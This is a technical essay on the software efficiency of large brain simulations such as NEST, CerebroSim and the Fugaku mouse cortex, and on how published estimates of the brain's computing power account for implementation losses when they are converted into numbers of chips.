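NEST also became much faster on ordinary processors, and much of the improvement came from newer machines. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) reports a tenfold improvement over 2018 from a later version of NEST and newer hardware together. The older system had to split the network across 12 machines with 288 cores in total, and communication between them slowed it down. The newer one had 128 cores in a single machine.

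Access to cache mattered more than the number of cores. When Kurth and colleagues added threads one at a time, the simulation suddenly slowed at the 33rd, the first that had to share its part of the largest cache with another. Spreading 64 threads over the whole machine instead of packing them onto one processor reduced the cache miss rate from 43% to 25%, and half the cores were then enough to run faster than real time. Spreading the threads this way requires only a different setting when the program starts, with no change to its code.

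*Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) best isolates the effect of software on NEST's speed, because it compares versions 3.5 and 3.8 on the same supercomputer. With the cortex model, the newer version spent 45% less time delivering spikes and 76% less time sorting them into outgoing messages. The reported total reduction is 60%, which is a speedup of 2.5 if it refers to the whole simulation. A simulation of a macaque monkey's visual cortex took 37% less time, a speedup of 1.6, and a random test network took 26% less, a speedup of 1.35.

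Part of this speedup only recovered speed that NEST had lost in an earlier redesign. The redesign had added points where all threads must wait for each other, and it made NEST slower for some networks. Nobody noticed until systematic tests a couple of years later. In a network whose synapses learn, Vogelsang and colleagues also tried looking up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. This cut delivery time by only about 5%, as one would expect if memory is the main constraint.

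Senk and colleagues report that running even a few-years-old version of NEST on a current machine is difficult in practice. This makes it hard to measure directly how much slower the 2018 version is.

### The time it takes to start a kernel

A faster graphics card cannot speed up GeNN indefinitely, because the program starts four kernels in every step. Each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, by a measurement on an older NVIDIA system, however little work the kernel does:

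4 × 2.5 microseconds ÷ 100 microseconds per step = 0.1

The real-time factor therefore cannot fall much below 0.1 with this design. At GeNN's best result of 0.27, a step takes 27 microseconds, and starting kernels may take up over a third of that. Even a card that did all the calculations instantly would make the simulation at most 2.7 times faster.

This floor depends on the program as well as the hardware. It would be 0.025 with one kernel per step, but a single kernel that ran for the whole simulation could avoid it, much as TileRT does for language models. That kernel would have to synchronize all parts of the chip between steps, which also takes time.

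Simulations on several machines face a similar limit on how short each step can be. At 100 times real time, each step has to finish within one microsecond, and sending a message over a modern supercomputer network takes about half of that. The neuroAIx system reached 5 microseconds per step partly because its developers built their own connections between the boards, with shortcuts between distant ones. Its speed comes from both software and hardware design, so it can't be used to estimate the software optimisation gap on an ordinary machine.

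### Neurons with more detail

Some simulations treat a neuron as a branching tree of cable segments, or compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. One model of rat cortex in *CoreNEURON* (Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues, 2019) has 219,422 neurons and about 100 million compartments, or about 450 per neuron. In each step, the program adds up the currents in every compartment, solves a system of equations for the new voltages and updates the ion channels. This takes far more arithmetic per neuron than the two-line update above, so a faster update can save more time.

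Kumbhar and colleagues rebuilt the part of NEURON, a simulator more than 30 years old, that carries out these steps, and called the result CoreNEURON. NEURON lets users inspect and change any part of a model while they work on it, so it stores the model as many small pieces of data that refer to each other by memory address. These are slow to read and take up a lot of space. A large supercomputer run doesn't need this flexibility, so CoreNEURON copies the finished model into plain arrays. The basic data for each synapse, for example, shrinks from 56 bytes to 8. The new code can also use vector instructions and graphics processors.

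Existing models ran 2 to 7 times faster and used 4 to 7 times less memory, with matching results. These gains are similar to those from better data layout in the Ninja gap study. Some research projects use millions of core-hours on the improved program. For large models, the memory savings can matter more than the speedup, because a model has to fit in the machine's memory to run.

### When the network spans many machines

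Speeding up the exchange of spikes can save more time in larger networks. In *OACM*, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated the cortex of a marmoset, a small monkey, using 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. In CORTEX, an existing simulator, communication and waiting took up more than 70% of the running time on 174 machines.

Their version lets each process continue without the latest spikes. If a late spike affects a neuron, the program returns that neuron to its earlier state and recalculates it. The processes wait for each other only once every 20 steps. The program does more arithmetic than CORTEX but ran up to 1.4 times faster.

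| Machines | NEST (seconds) | New version (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 72.1 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| 87 | 89.4 | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| 116 | 124.6 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| 174 | 295.1 | 13.0 | 22.6 |

The speedup of 22.6 is a poor measure of the gap because it comes from running NEST on 174 machines, and NEST became slower as machines were added. Comparing the best run of each program gives a factor of 5.5, though the new version used three times as many machines. With 58 machines each, the factor is 4. The developers of the new version also ran the NEST tests, and an expert might have found better settings for it. The best run simulated 1.5 seconds of biological time with a real-time factor of 8.7.

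### A human-sized network on LineShine

Some of the same researchers have since reported simulating a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). They ran it on 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses do not learn. They used brain scans to set how many neurons to place in each small volume of the brain and how densely to connect the volumes, but the individual connections are random.

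CerebroSim combines three techniques, one each for exchange, delivery and memory.

**Sending spikes in bundles.** A process sends messages averaging 357 bytes to about 19,000 others. Network links come close to full speed only with packets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so a message of this size would use around 4% of a link's capacity. CerebroSim passes messages through intermediate processes, which combine those going in the same direction. Because of synaptic delays, a spike takes effect on average 76 steps after the neuron sends it, so the program sends urgent spikes first and the others while it is calculating. This method made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than with a standard routine that sends every spike to every process, most of which discard it.

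CerebroSim assigns each neuron to a single thread, so two threads can't overwrite each other's result by delivering spikes to the same neuron at the same moment. Programs usually prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait for the other, but CerebroSim doesn't need them. Each thread goes through all the incoming spikes and processes only the synapses that lead to its own neurons. The program also keeps its synapse data in the processor's fastest memory and requests the next synapse while it works on the current one. Requesting data further ahead was less effective, because much of it turned out to be useless. Dividing the neurons among threads shortened the running time on 144, 288 and 576 nodes, mostly by speeding up spike delivery. On 144 nodes, the time for everything else also fell, from 66.1 to 45.9 seconds, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a more even distribution of work.

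**Recalculating synapses instead of storing them.** Each process normally keeps an index with an entry for every neuron in the network, although most of those neurons have no connection to its own. Leaving out the empty entries reduced memory use to 65% of the original. Not storing the synapses saved more, reducing memory use to 21.8% of the original with little effect on running time. This works because a random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. The program derives a seed from the sending neuron's number and a few other values, and regenerates the same targets, weights and delays whenever that neuron spikes.

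Regenerating synapses from a seed takes extra arithmetic but avoids storing them, which makes sense on a machine whose arithmetic units are mostly idle. It works only while the synapses stay fixed, because the seed can't reproduce changes made by learning.

Because regeneration saves memory, the model needs fewer machines. The whole-brain run fits on 4,608 nodes. If regeneration saves as much at this scale as it did in the test, which covered 0.8% of the brain's regions, the same model without regeneration would need about 4,608 ÷ 0.218 ≈ 21,000 nodes, or nearly all of LineShine's 22,680.

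CerebroSim also scales well to more nodes. Going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made the whole-brain simulation 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal of 4. A model half the size scaled less well. Its efficiency fell to 71% on 18,432 nodes because each node had too little calculation to do while messages were in transit.

Feng and colleagues do not state how much biological time they simulated, and they give no real-time factor. When they increased the number of nodes from 144 to 18,432 and grew the network in proportion, the calculation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. Without the simulated time, we can't tell whether CerebroSim runs close to real time or hundreds of times slower.

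### What 1.1% of peak means

The whole-brain run performed 24.44 PFLOP/s, where one PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s. Each node has a peak of 120.6 TFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, so the utilisation was

18,432 × 120.6 TFLOP/s ≈ 2,220 PFLOP/s

24.44 ÷ 2,220 ≈ 1.1%

Dividing 100% by 1.1% suggests that better software could make the simulation 90 times faster. That would be true only if the simulation could keep the arithmetic units busy, and the roofline bound rules this out for much of the work. A node can read about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory, so its ridge point is 120.6 ÷ 8, or about 15 operations per byte. Delivering a spike to a neuron whose data is not in the cache takes one addition for a 64-byte cache line. A program that did nothing else could reach at most

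8 trillion bytes per second ÷ 64 bytes ≈ 0.125 TFLOP/s

per node, or 0.1% of peak. CerebroSim averages 1.33 TFLOP/s per node, presumably because neuron updates do more arithmetic for each byte and because some data is already in the cache.

The peak also includes the processor's matrix units, which suit large tables of numbers but are of little use for scattered additions. CerebroSim uses them to generate random numbers, but with integer operations, which do not count as FLOP. Adding floating-point work would raise the utilisation without making the simulation faster.

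The size of the software optimisation gap is unknown, because measuring it would require a faster program for the same model on the same machine. The measured effect of bundling messages, a factor of 1.6 to 3.6, shows how large the gap can be between standard and specialised communication methods. Further gains of this size seem possible, but a 90-fold gain does not seem possible.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

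A simulation with much more detailed neurons also reached only a small share of its machine's peak. In 2025, a team simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. As Feng and colleagues summarise it, the run covered 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes, at an estimated 7.31 PFLOP/s. That is 0.05 TFLOP/s per node, or less than 2% of a node's peak of roughly 3 TFLOP/s.

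| | CerebroSim on LineShine | Mouse cortex on Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 26 billion |
| Nodes | 18,432 | 145,728 |
| Performance | 24.44 PFLOP/s | 7.31 PFLOP/s (estimated) |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 280,000 | 810 million |

The Fugaku run used nearly 3,000 times as many FLOP/s per neuron as CerebroSim. This ratio would equal the difference in computation each neuron requires only if both simulations ran at the same speed relative to biology, and CerebroSim's speed is unknown. A mouse neuron in the Fugaku model also has about 2,900 synapses, against 1,200 in CerebroSim. Still, a factor this large is hard to explain without the difference in neuron detail. No software improvement to any of these simulators comes close to it, so the hardware needed to simulate a brain depends much more on how detailed its neurons have to be than on how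 well the code is written.

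## What estimates of the brain's computing power assume about software

Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's activity a computer has to reproduce. They also account for slow software in different ways, which is easy to miss when all their results are in FLOP/s.

Suppose a program simulates a thousandth of a brain in real time, at 1% utilisation, on a machine with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Multiplying the machine's peak by 1,000 gives an estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Multiplying the 10¹³ operations the program actually performs each second by 1,000 gives 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If programmers doubled the program's speed without changing its calculations, the first estimate would halve and the second would stay the same. Someone buying hardware for the simulation has to raise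 the second estimate to allow for low utilisation. The first already includes that allowance, so raising it too would lead them to buy 100 times too much hardware.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, bases his main estimate on counting operations. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the signals between brain cells:

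- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reaching synapses per second
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates used much higher firing rates, some around 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith chose a low rate mainly because spikes use energy. By one calculation from 2003, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He thinks 10 spikes per second is possible but unlikely. That rate would raise the top of his range tenfold.

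At 1 FLOP per spike, the program only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, much like the delivery step in the cortex simulations. The upper figure of 100 FLOP is enough for a model in which the effect of each spike rises and fades over time, which takes about 40 FLOP. Carlsmith separately allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which is one of his largest uncertainties.

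The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, this again takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low figure is for a simple threshold function that runs every 10 milliseconds and takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The high figure is for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane and takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron. The neurons in the cortex simulations need six operations every 0.1 milliseconds, or 60,000 FLOP/s each, so 10¹¹ of them would need 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

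Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through whole regions, would add much, because most of them are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%, partly because of the brain's limited energy supply. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, and he thinks each useful operation in the brain probably erases at least one bit.

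Estimates that count spikes already assume a fairly efficient algorithm that does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once per millisecond would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as one that updated synapses only when spikes arrived. Simulators such as NEST skip idle synapses, but ordinary neural-network programs usually carry out the equivalent multiplications by zero. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, not a feature of the brain's tasks.

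### A computer that never waits

Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and communication capacity to use all of its FLOP/s "without significant overheads". He rules out only absurd amounts of either, such as enough memory to store a giant table of ready-made answers. His figures therefore assume 100% utilisation and exclude all implementation losses.

Carlsmith makes this assumption to isolate the number of operations a computer has to perform, however good its memory is. But he says that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling, and gives the example of a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so his program generated the connections again at every time step. Carlsmith's range does not allow for this kind of work. He warns that one can't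 tell from his figures alone which real computers could match a person.

The excluded losses are probably largest at the bottom of his range. If each spike requires loading one cache line, as in the LineShine calculation, the arithmetic intensity is about 0.016 operations per byte with 1 FLOP per spike and 1.6 with 100. Both are far below LineShine's ridge point of 15, so a program using 100 FLOPs per spike could take about as long as one using 1. The hundredfold difference in FLOP/s might then make little difference to the hardware needed. This holds only if the more detailed synapse model doesn't need much more data, and it would probably need some.

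### Scaling up from existing programs

The functional method starts with a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales up its computing needs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec, a roboticist, knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres and processes about ten images per second:

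- 1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second)
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the approximate ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's = 100 million MIPS

This is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Grace (2015) converts it to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a relationship between the two measures in real computers.

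Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS explicitly assumes very efficient software. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send up to 1,000 precisely timed spikes a second. His figure is for "very efficient programs that imitate the aggregate function of thousand-neuron assemblies". Each group of a thousand neurons gets 1 MIPS, and by his account the best vision programs at that speed were "finely hand-crafted". Less careful code would need more than 100 million MIPS.

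The figure also depends on how efficient the vision programs of the time were. If they had needed 200 instructions per detection, Moravec's estimate would have been twice as high. An instruction count includes some overhead that a FLOP count leaves out, such as loading numbers and keeping track of loops, but it does not include time spent waiting for memory.

Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his estimate, and the machine played about as well as Garry Kasparov. He found it plausible that a human brain would be a thirtieth as efficient at chess as at the things it evolved to do. But this check depends heavily on the best program available, and better software has since undermined it. In tests by the forum user hippke, Stockfish 8 reached roughly Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. By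 Moravec's reasoning, the brain would then be less than a millionth as efficient at chess, rather than a thirtieth.

Another objection is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adapts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object will be. The scaling factor is also uncertain. Carlsmith finds values between 1,000 and 1 million, depending on whether he compares neurons, mass, volume, energy use or synapses. Moravec defended scaling by volume and mass, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

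The choice of program can matter even more. Carlsmith repeats the calculation with two neural networks that predict the spikes leaving an animal's retina.

| Program used for the retina | Retina (per second) | Whole brain (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10⁹ instructions | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions |
| Convolutional network (2019) | 10¹³ FLOP | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
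| Recurrent network (2017) | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP |

The networks predict individual spikes, which is a harder task, but their designers were not trying to find the program that needs the least computation. Carlsmith's figure for the convolutional network also depends on how many cells share its calculations. The network uses about 20 billion FLOP to predict one second of output from one cell. Most of that computation is in layers that all the cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 22.4 billion FLOP, or 9 million per cell. Carlsmith uses the shared figure, rounded to 10 million. Without sharing, his estimate would be about 2,000 times higher. He treats both network-based results as weak evidence for a figure above his main range.

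He applies the same method to the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies images about as accurately as people on a standard test. It needs 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second. In his middle scenario, truly human-level recognition takes 100 times as much and occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity:

10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

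Carlsmith calls these percentages and the factor of 100 "very made-up". The figure of 10⁹ FLOP also depends on the choice of network. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, needs about ten times as many FLOP, so the same calculation would give 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Even EfficientNet-B2's count includes multiplications by zero. Cerebras, which sells chips designed to skip these, has said they make up 50% to 98% of the multiplications in neural networks. At those rates, skipping them all would lower the estimate by a factor of 2 to 50.

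The visual-cortex estimate is based on a neural network's FLOP count, which leaves out the time the chip spends waiting, so it excludes implementation losses. It still includes every operation that a better algorithm would avoid.

### Emulating the brain

Matching the brain's performance means doing its tasks equally well by any method. This usually takes far less computation than emulation, which means reproducing the brain's internal processes. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation emulation would take at different levels of detail, and Grace and Carlsmith both report their figures.

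| What the program models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical processes within neurons | 10²² |
| Chemical concentrations as well (the "metabolome") | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual spikes (10¹⁸) and the metabolome (10²⁵). Carlsmith points out that people who attend such a workshop are unlikely to be representative.

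Simulating a system's parts can take far more computation than doing the system's job, as computer chips show. NVIDIA's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Somebody who didn't know how it worked might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. In a real example, programmers simulated the transistors of a 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, and their computer took about a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the chip. The simulation's code may account for some of this slowness, and Carlsmith notes that other emulations may be more efficient.

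The brain may likewise contain much detail that its tasks don't require. Individual neurons are unreliable, so many of them may represent the same information, and by one estimate about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that used those variables directly would need far fewer operations. But nobody knows which details are safe to leave out, so an emulation copies them and may calculate many things that have no effect on behaviour.

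Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons also assumes a less efficient algorithm than Carlsmith's. By his reading, they multiply the number of entities in the model by the FLOP per entity and the number of time steps per second. For spiking neurons, he gets

10¹⁵ entities × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

This is ten times their published 10¹⁸, so he doubts the published figure. If the entities are synapses and the program updates them only when a spike arrives, the same 10 FLOP would give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 0.1 to 1 spike per second. The difference therefore reflects programming as well as biological detail. Both calculations count operations and exclude implementation losses.

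Izhikevich's estimate probably includes software inefficiency. He thought a real-time brain simulation would require about a million processors running at 384 GHz, or 3.8 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles per second. He gave the answer in processors rather than FLOP/s, so he probably scaled it up from the running time of his own simulation. If so, the estimate includes the cycles his processors spent waiting for memory and regenerating connections, and faster code would lower it directly.

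### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how fast they pass messages. It measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from the supercomputer benchmark Graph 500. The benchmark uses a large random network of points joined by connections, called edges. The computer starts at one point, finds all its neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The search involves hardly any arithmetic, so the score mostly depends on how fast the machine can reach scattered data.

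AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treats neurons as points, synapses as edges and each spike reaching a synapse as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

In November 2014, the American supercomputer Sequoia had the highest score of any computer, 0.24 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The top of the brain's range was about 27 times higher.

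Communication seems to be the better basis for comparison. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals and are relatively easy to count, whereas nobody knows how many "operations" a brain performs. AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy on communication, which suggests that communication is important to how the brain works. In the cortex simulations, delivering and exchanging spikes often took more time than arithmetic, which supports the same conclusion.

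The comparison is approximate, because a brain cannot run the benchmark. A point in the benchmark's network has 32 connections on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, and expects the brain's many local connections to be easier for a computer to follow than random ones. The count also ignores communication within neurons. AI Impacts interprets the range as a lower limit for simulating the brain's connections and spikes. A program that matched the brain's performance in some other way might need less communication.

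Like Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimate, the brain's TEPS figure is a count of events and excludes implementation losses. A computer's TEPS score, however, comes from timing a real program, so it includes every delay in memory and in the network. A comparison in TEPS therefore allows for the losses in that program. Better search code would raise the computer's score but leave the brain's figure unchanged.

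A conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s shows the size of these losses. In eight supercomputers, AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 590 FLOP/s per TEPS. Applied to the brain, this ratio gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 1 FLOP per spike, the same spikes would need only 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The ratio is so high because these machines can use little of their arithmetic speed when they have to fetch scattered data. It corresponds to a utilisation of 0.17%, close to the 0.1% limit calculated earlier for spike delivery on LineShine.

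Another comparison based on communication gives a much lower result. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that neurons exchange about 10¹¹ bytes per second with nearby neurons. A V100 can read 10¹² bytes per second from its memory and has a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the brain has a similar balance of communication and computation, it needs no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But a chip reaches its full memory bandwidth only when it reads data in an orderly way, while the TEPS benchmark measures scattered access. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Carlsmith puts little weight on either result.

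AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) lists the brain at between about 3 × 10¹³ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The low end matches Moravec's estimate for efficient programs and the high end matches Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the metabolome, so the range combines estimates for very different goals. The range for TEPS, a measure of communication speed, spans only a factor of 36, largely because it covers a single level of detail. AI Impacts also warns against adding the cost of the FLOP/s to the cost of the TEPS, because a machine bought for its communication speed also comes with arithmetic speed.

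### Which losses each figure includes

| Estimate | Result | Starting point | Implementation losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Spikes and neurons | Excluded |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Operations in an image classifier | Excluded |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | Instructions in vision programs | Extra instructions included, waiting excluded |
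| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the levels favoured at the workshop | Modelled parts × time steps | Excluded |
| Izhikevich | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles per second | Probably the running time of a simulation | Probably included |
| AI Impacts, TEPS | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | Spikes | Excluded for the brain, included in computers' scores |
| AI Impacts, converted to FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | TEPS and supercomputer speeds | Included |

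The last column does not cover algorithmic inefficiency. Even a spike count may include some of this inefficiency, if the brain uses more spikes than its tasks require.

### Enough, but perhaps not the minimum

None of Carlsmith's methods gives the minimum FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

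The brain's design may leave room for improvement, because evolution had to work with slow, unreliable cells, a small energy supply and a genome too short to specify every connection, and it could never start over. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it, though he notes that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary.

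Christiano expects that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and is close to the best possible efficiency. If so, the minimum computing power needed to match the brain on every task could not be far below the brain's own. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

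## From a brain estimate to a number of machines

If a brain estimate excludes implementation losses, as Carlsmith's does, it takes one division to find the hardware it requires:

peak FLOP/s needed = brain estimate ÷ utilisation

Dividing the result by one chip's peak performance gives the number of chips.

The calculations below assume a chip much like NVIDIA's B200, with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 192 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

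### Arithmetic alone

At 40% utilisation, reaching Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s requires a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1.1 chips. The table shows the results for other utilisations and for both ends of Carlsmith's main range.

| Utilisation | Example | Chips for 10¹³ FLOP/s | Chips for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Chips for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | Best attention kernel | 0.006 | 0.6 | 63 |
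| 40% | Well-run training | 0.01 | 1.1 | 111 |
| 21% | Beam's main training stage | 0.02 | 2.1 | 212 |
| 1.1% | CerebroSim's whole-brain run | 0.4 | 40 | 4,040 |

The number of chips varies 65-fold with utilisation and 10,000-fold with the brain estimate. Most of the 65-fold spread comes from the last row, and the other three rows differ by a factor of only 3.4. If the brain's computation could run as efficiently as a neural network, the quality of the code would therefore hardly matter compared with the uncertainty in the brain estimate.

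The last row probably gives too few chips for a program that simulates spikes. CerebroSim's 1.1% utilisation is relative to a peak of 120.6 TFLOP/s per node. The assumed chip has 19 times that peak but about the same memory bandwidth, which limits the speed of much of the simulation. If the program ran no faster on this chip than on a LineShine node, it would run at 1.33 TFLOP/s, or 0.06% of peak, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 750 chips instead of 40. So for memory-bound programs, the utilisation measured on one chip can be badly wrong for another.

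### Storing the synapses

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out memory, so it has to be added separately. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the program stores each one's strength in a single byte, and it reads each strength once per second. Then a simulation at the speed of life needs

- **Storage:** 10¹⁴ bytes (100 terabytes, or TB) ÷ 192 GB ≈ 521 chips
- **Reading:** 100 TB per second ÷ 8 TB per second ≈ 13 chips
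- **Arithmetic:** 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation ≈ 1.1 chips

Storage determines the number of chips. Together, 521 chips have a peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the simulation needs less than 0.1% of that. Faster arithmetic code would therefore not reduce the number of chips. Running the simulation slower than real time wouldn't either, because the synapses would take up just as much space.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of brains the size of a mammal's more than processing power does. A single GPU can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's.

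The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Chips for storage | Chips for reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 521 | 13 |
| 10¹⁵ synapses | 5,208 | 125 |
| 5 bits per synapse | 326 | 8 |
| 0.1 reads per synapse per second | 521 | 1.3 |
| 6 bytes per synapse, to include its target | 3,125 | 75 |
| 64 bytes fetched for each read | 521 | 800 |

One byte per synapse is enough only if the program can work out which neuron each synapse leads to without storing it. Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits, or almost five bytes, so storing the target with every synapse raises the total to about six bytes. A program could instead store the strengths in a matrix, where an entry's position shows its target, but most entries would be zero because most possible connections don't exist. If the matrix had ten entries for every real synapse, it would fill about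 5,200 chips.

The last row is the only one in which reading takes more chips than storage. It describes a program that jumps around in memory and fetches a 64-byte block for each byte it uses. A better data layout could cut the chips needed for reading from 800 to 13, a 64-fold implementation gain. The machine would still need 521 chips for storage, so it would shrink by a factor of only 1.5.

CerebroSim regenerates synapses from a seed, which doesn't work for those that learning has changed, but a program could store only those and regenerate the rest. Each stored synapse would need about two bytes for its position in the sending neuron's list and one for its strength. If learning had changed 10% of the synapses, the changed ones would fit on 156 chips. If it had changed more than a third, storing the strength of every synapse would take less space.

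The chips also have to exchange spikes, and how well the software handles this could determine whether the machine runs in real time. If 86 billion neurons each fire once per second and a spike takes up five bytes, they produce 430 GB per second. Most of the 521 chips would need most of these spikes, unless the program placed neurons that share many connections on the same chip. Beam's training chips could each exchange about 50 GB per second with other racks, so sending every spike separately to every chip would require almost nine times the capacity of those links. If each rack of 72 chips received every spike only once and distributed it internally, each chip's outside link would carry about 6 GB per second. The faster links inside the rack could handle the rest, provided the delays for small messages don't add up.

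### Running many copies

A machine that uses less than 0.1% of its arithmetic capacity has room for more work, as Jacob Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency*, a long forum essay. He estimates that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at low speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies of it at once. Batching in language models works on the same principle.

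On the assumed chips, the arithmetic would be enough for

521 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 40% ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 470 copies

or 1.1 chips per copy. But the copies can share their synapses only while they have the same memories. Once they learn different things, the machine has to store the differences for each of them.

Sharing weights also saves few memory reads if the copies simulate individual spikes. A language model uses the same weights for every user in a batch, whereas a spiking simulation reads a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once per second and each time step is one millisecond, a copy needs a given synapse in one step out of 1,000. Copies thinking about different things would rarely need it in the same step. Memory bandwidth would then limit the machine to about 42 copies, or 13 chips each. To run 470, the developers would need a different algorithm that uses its weights in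 a regular pattern, as today's neural networks do.

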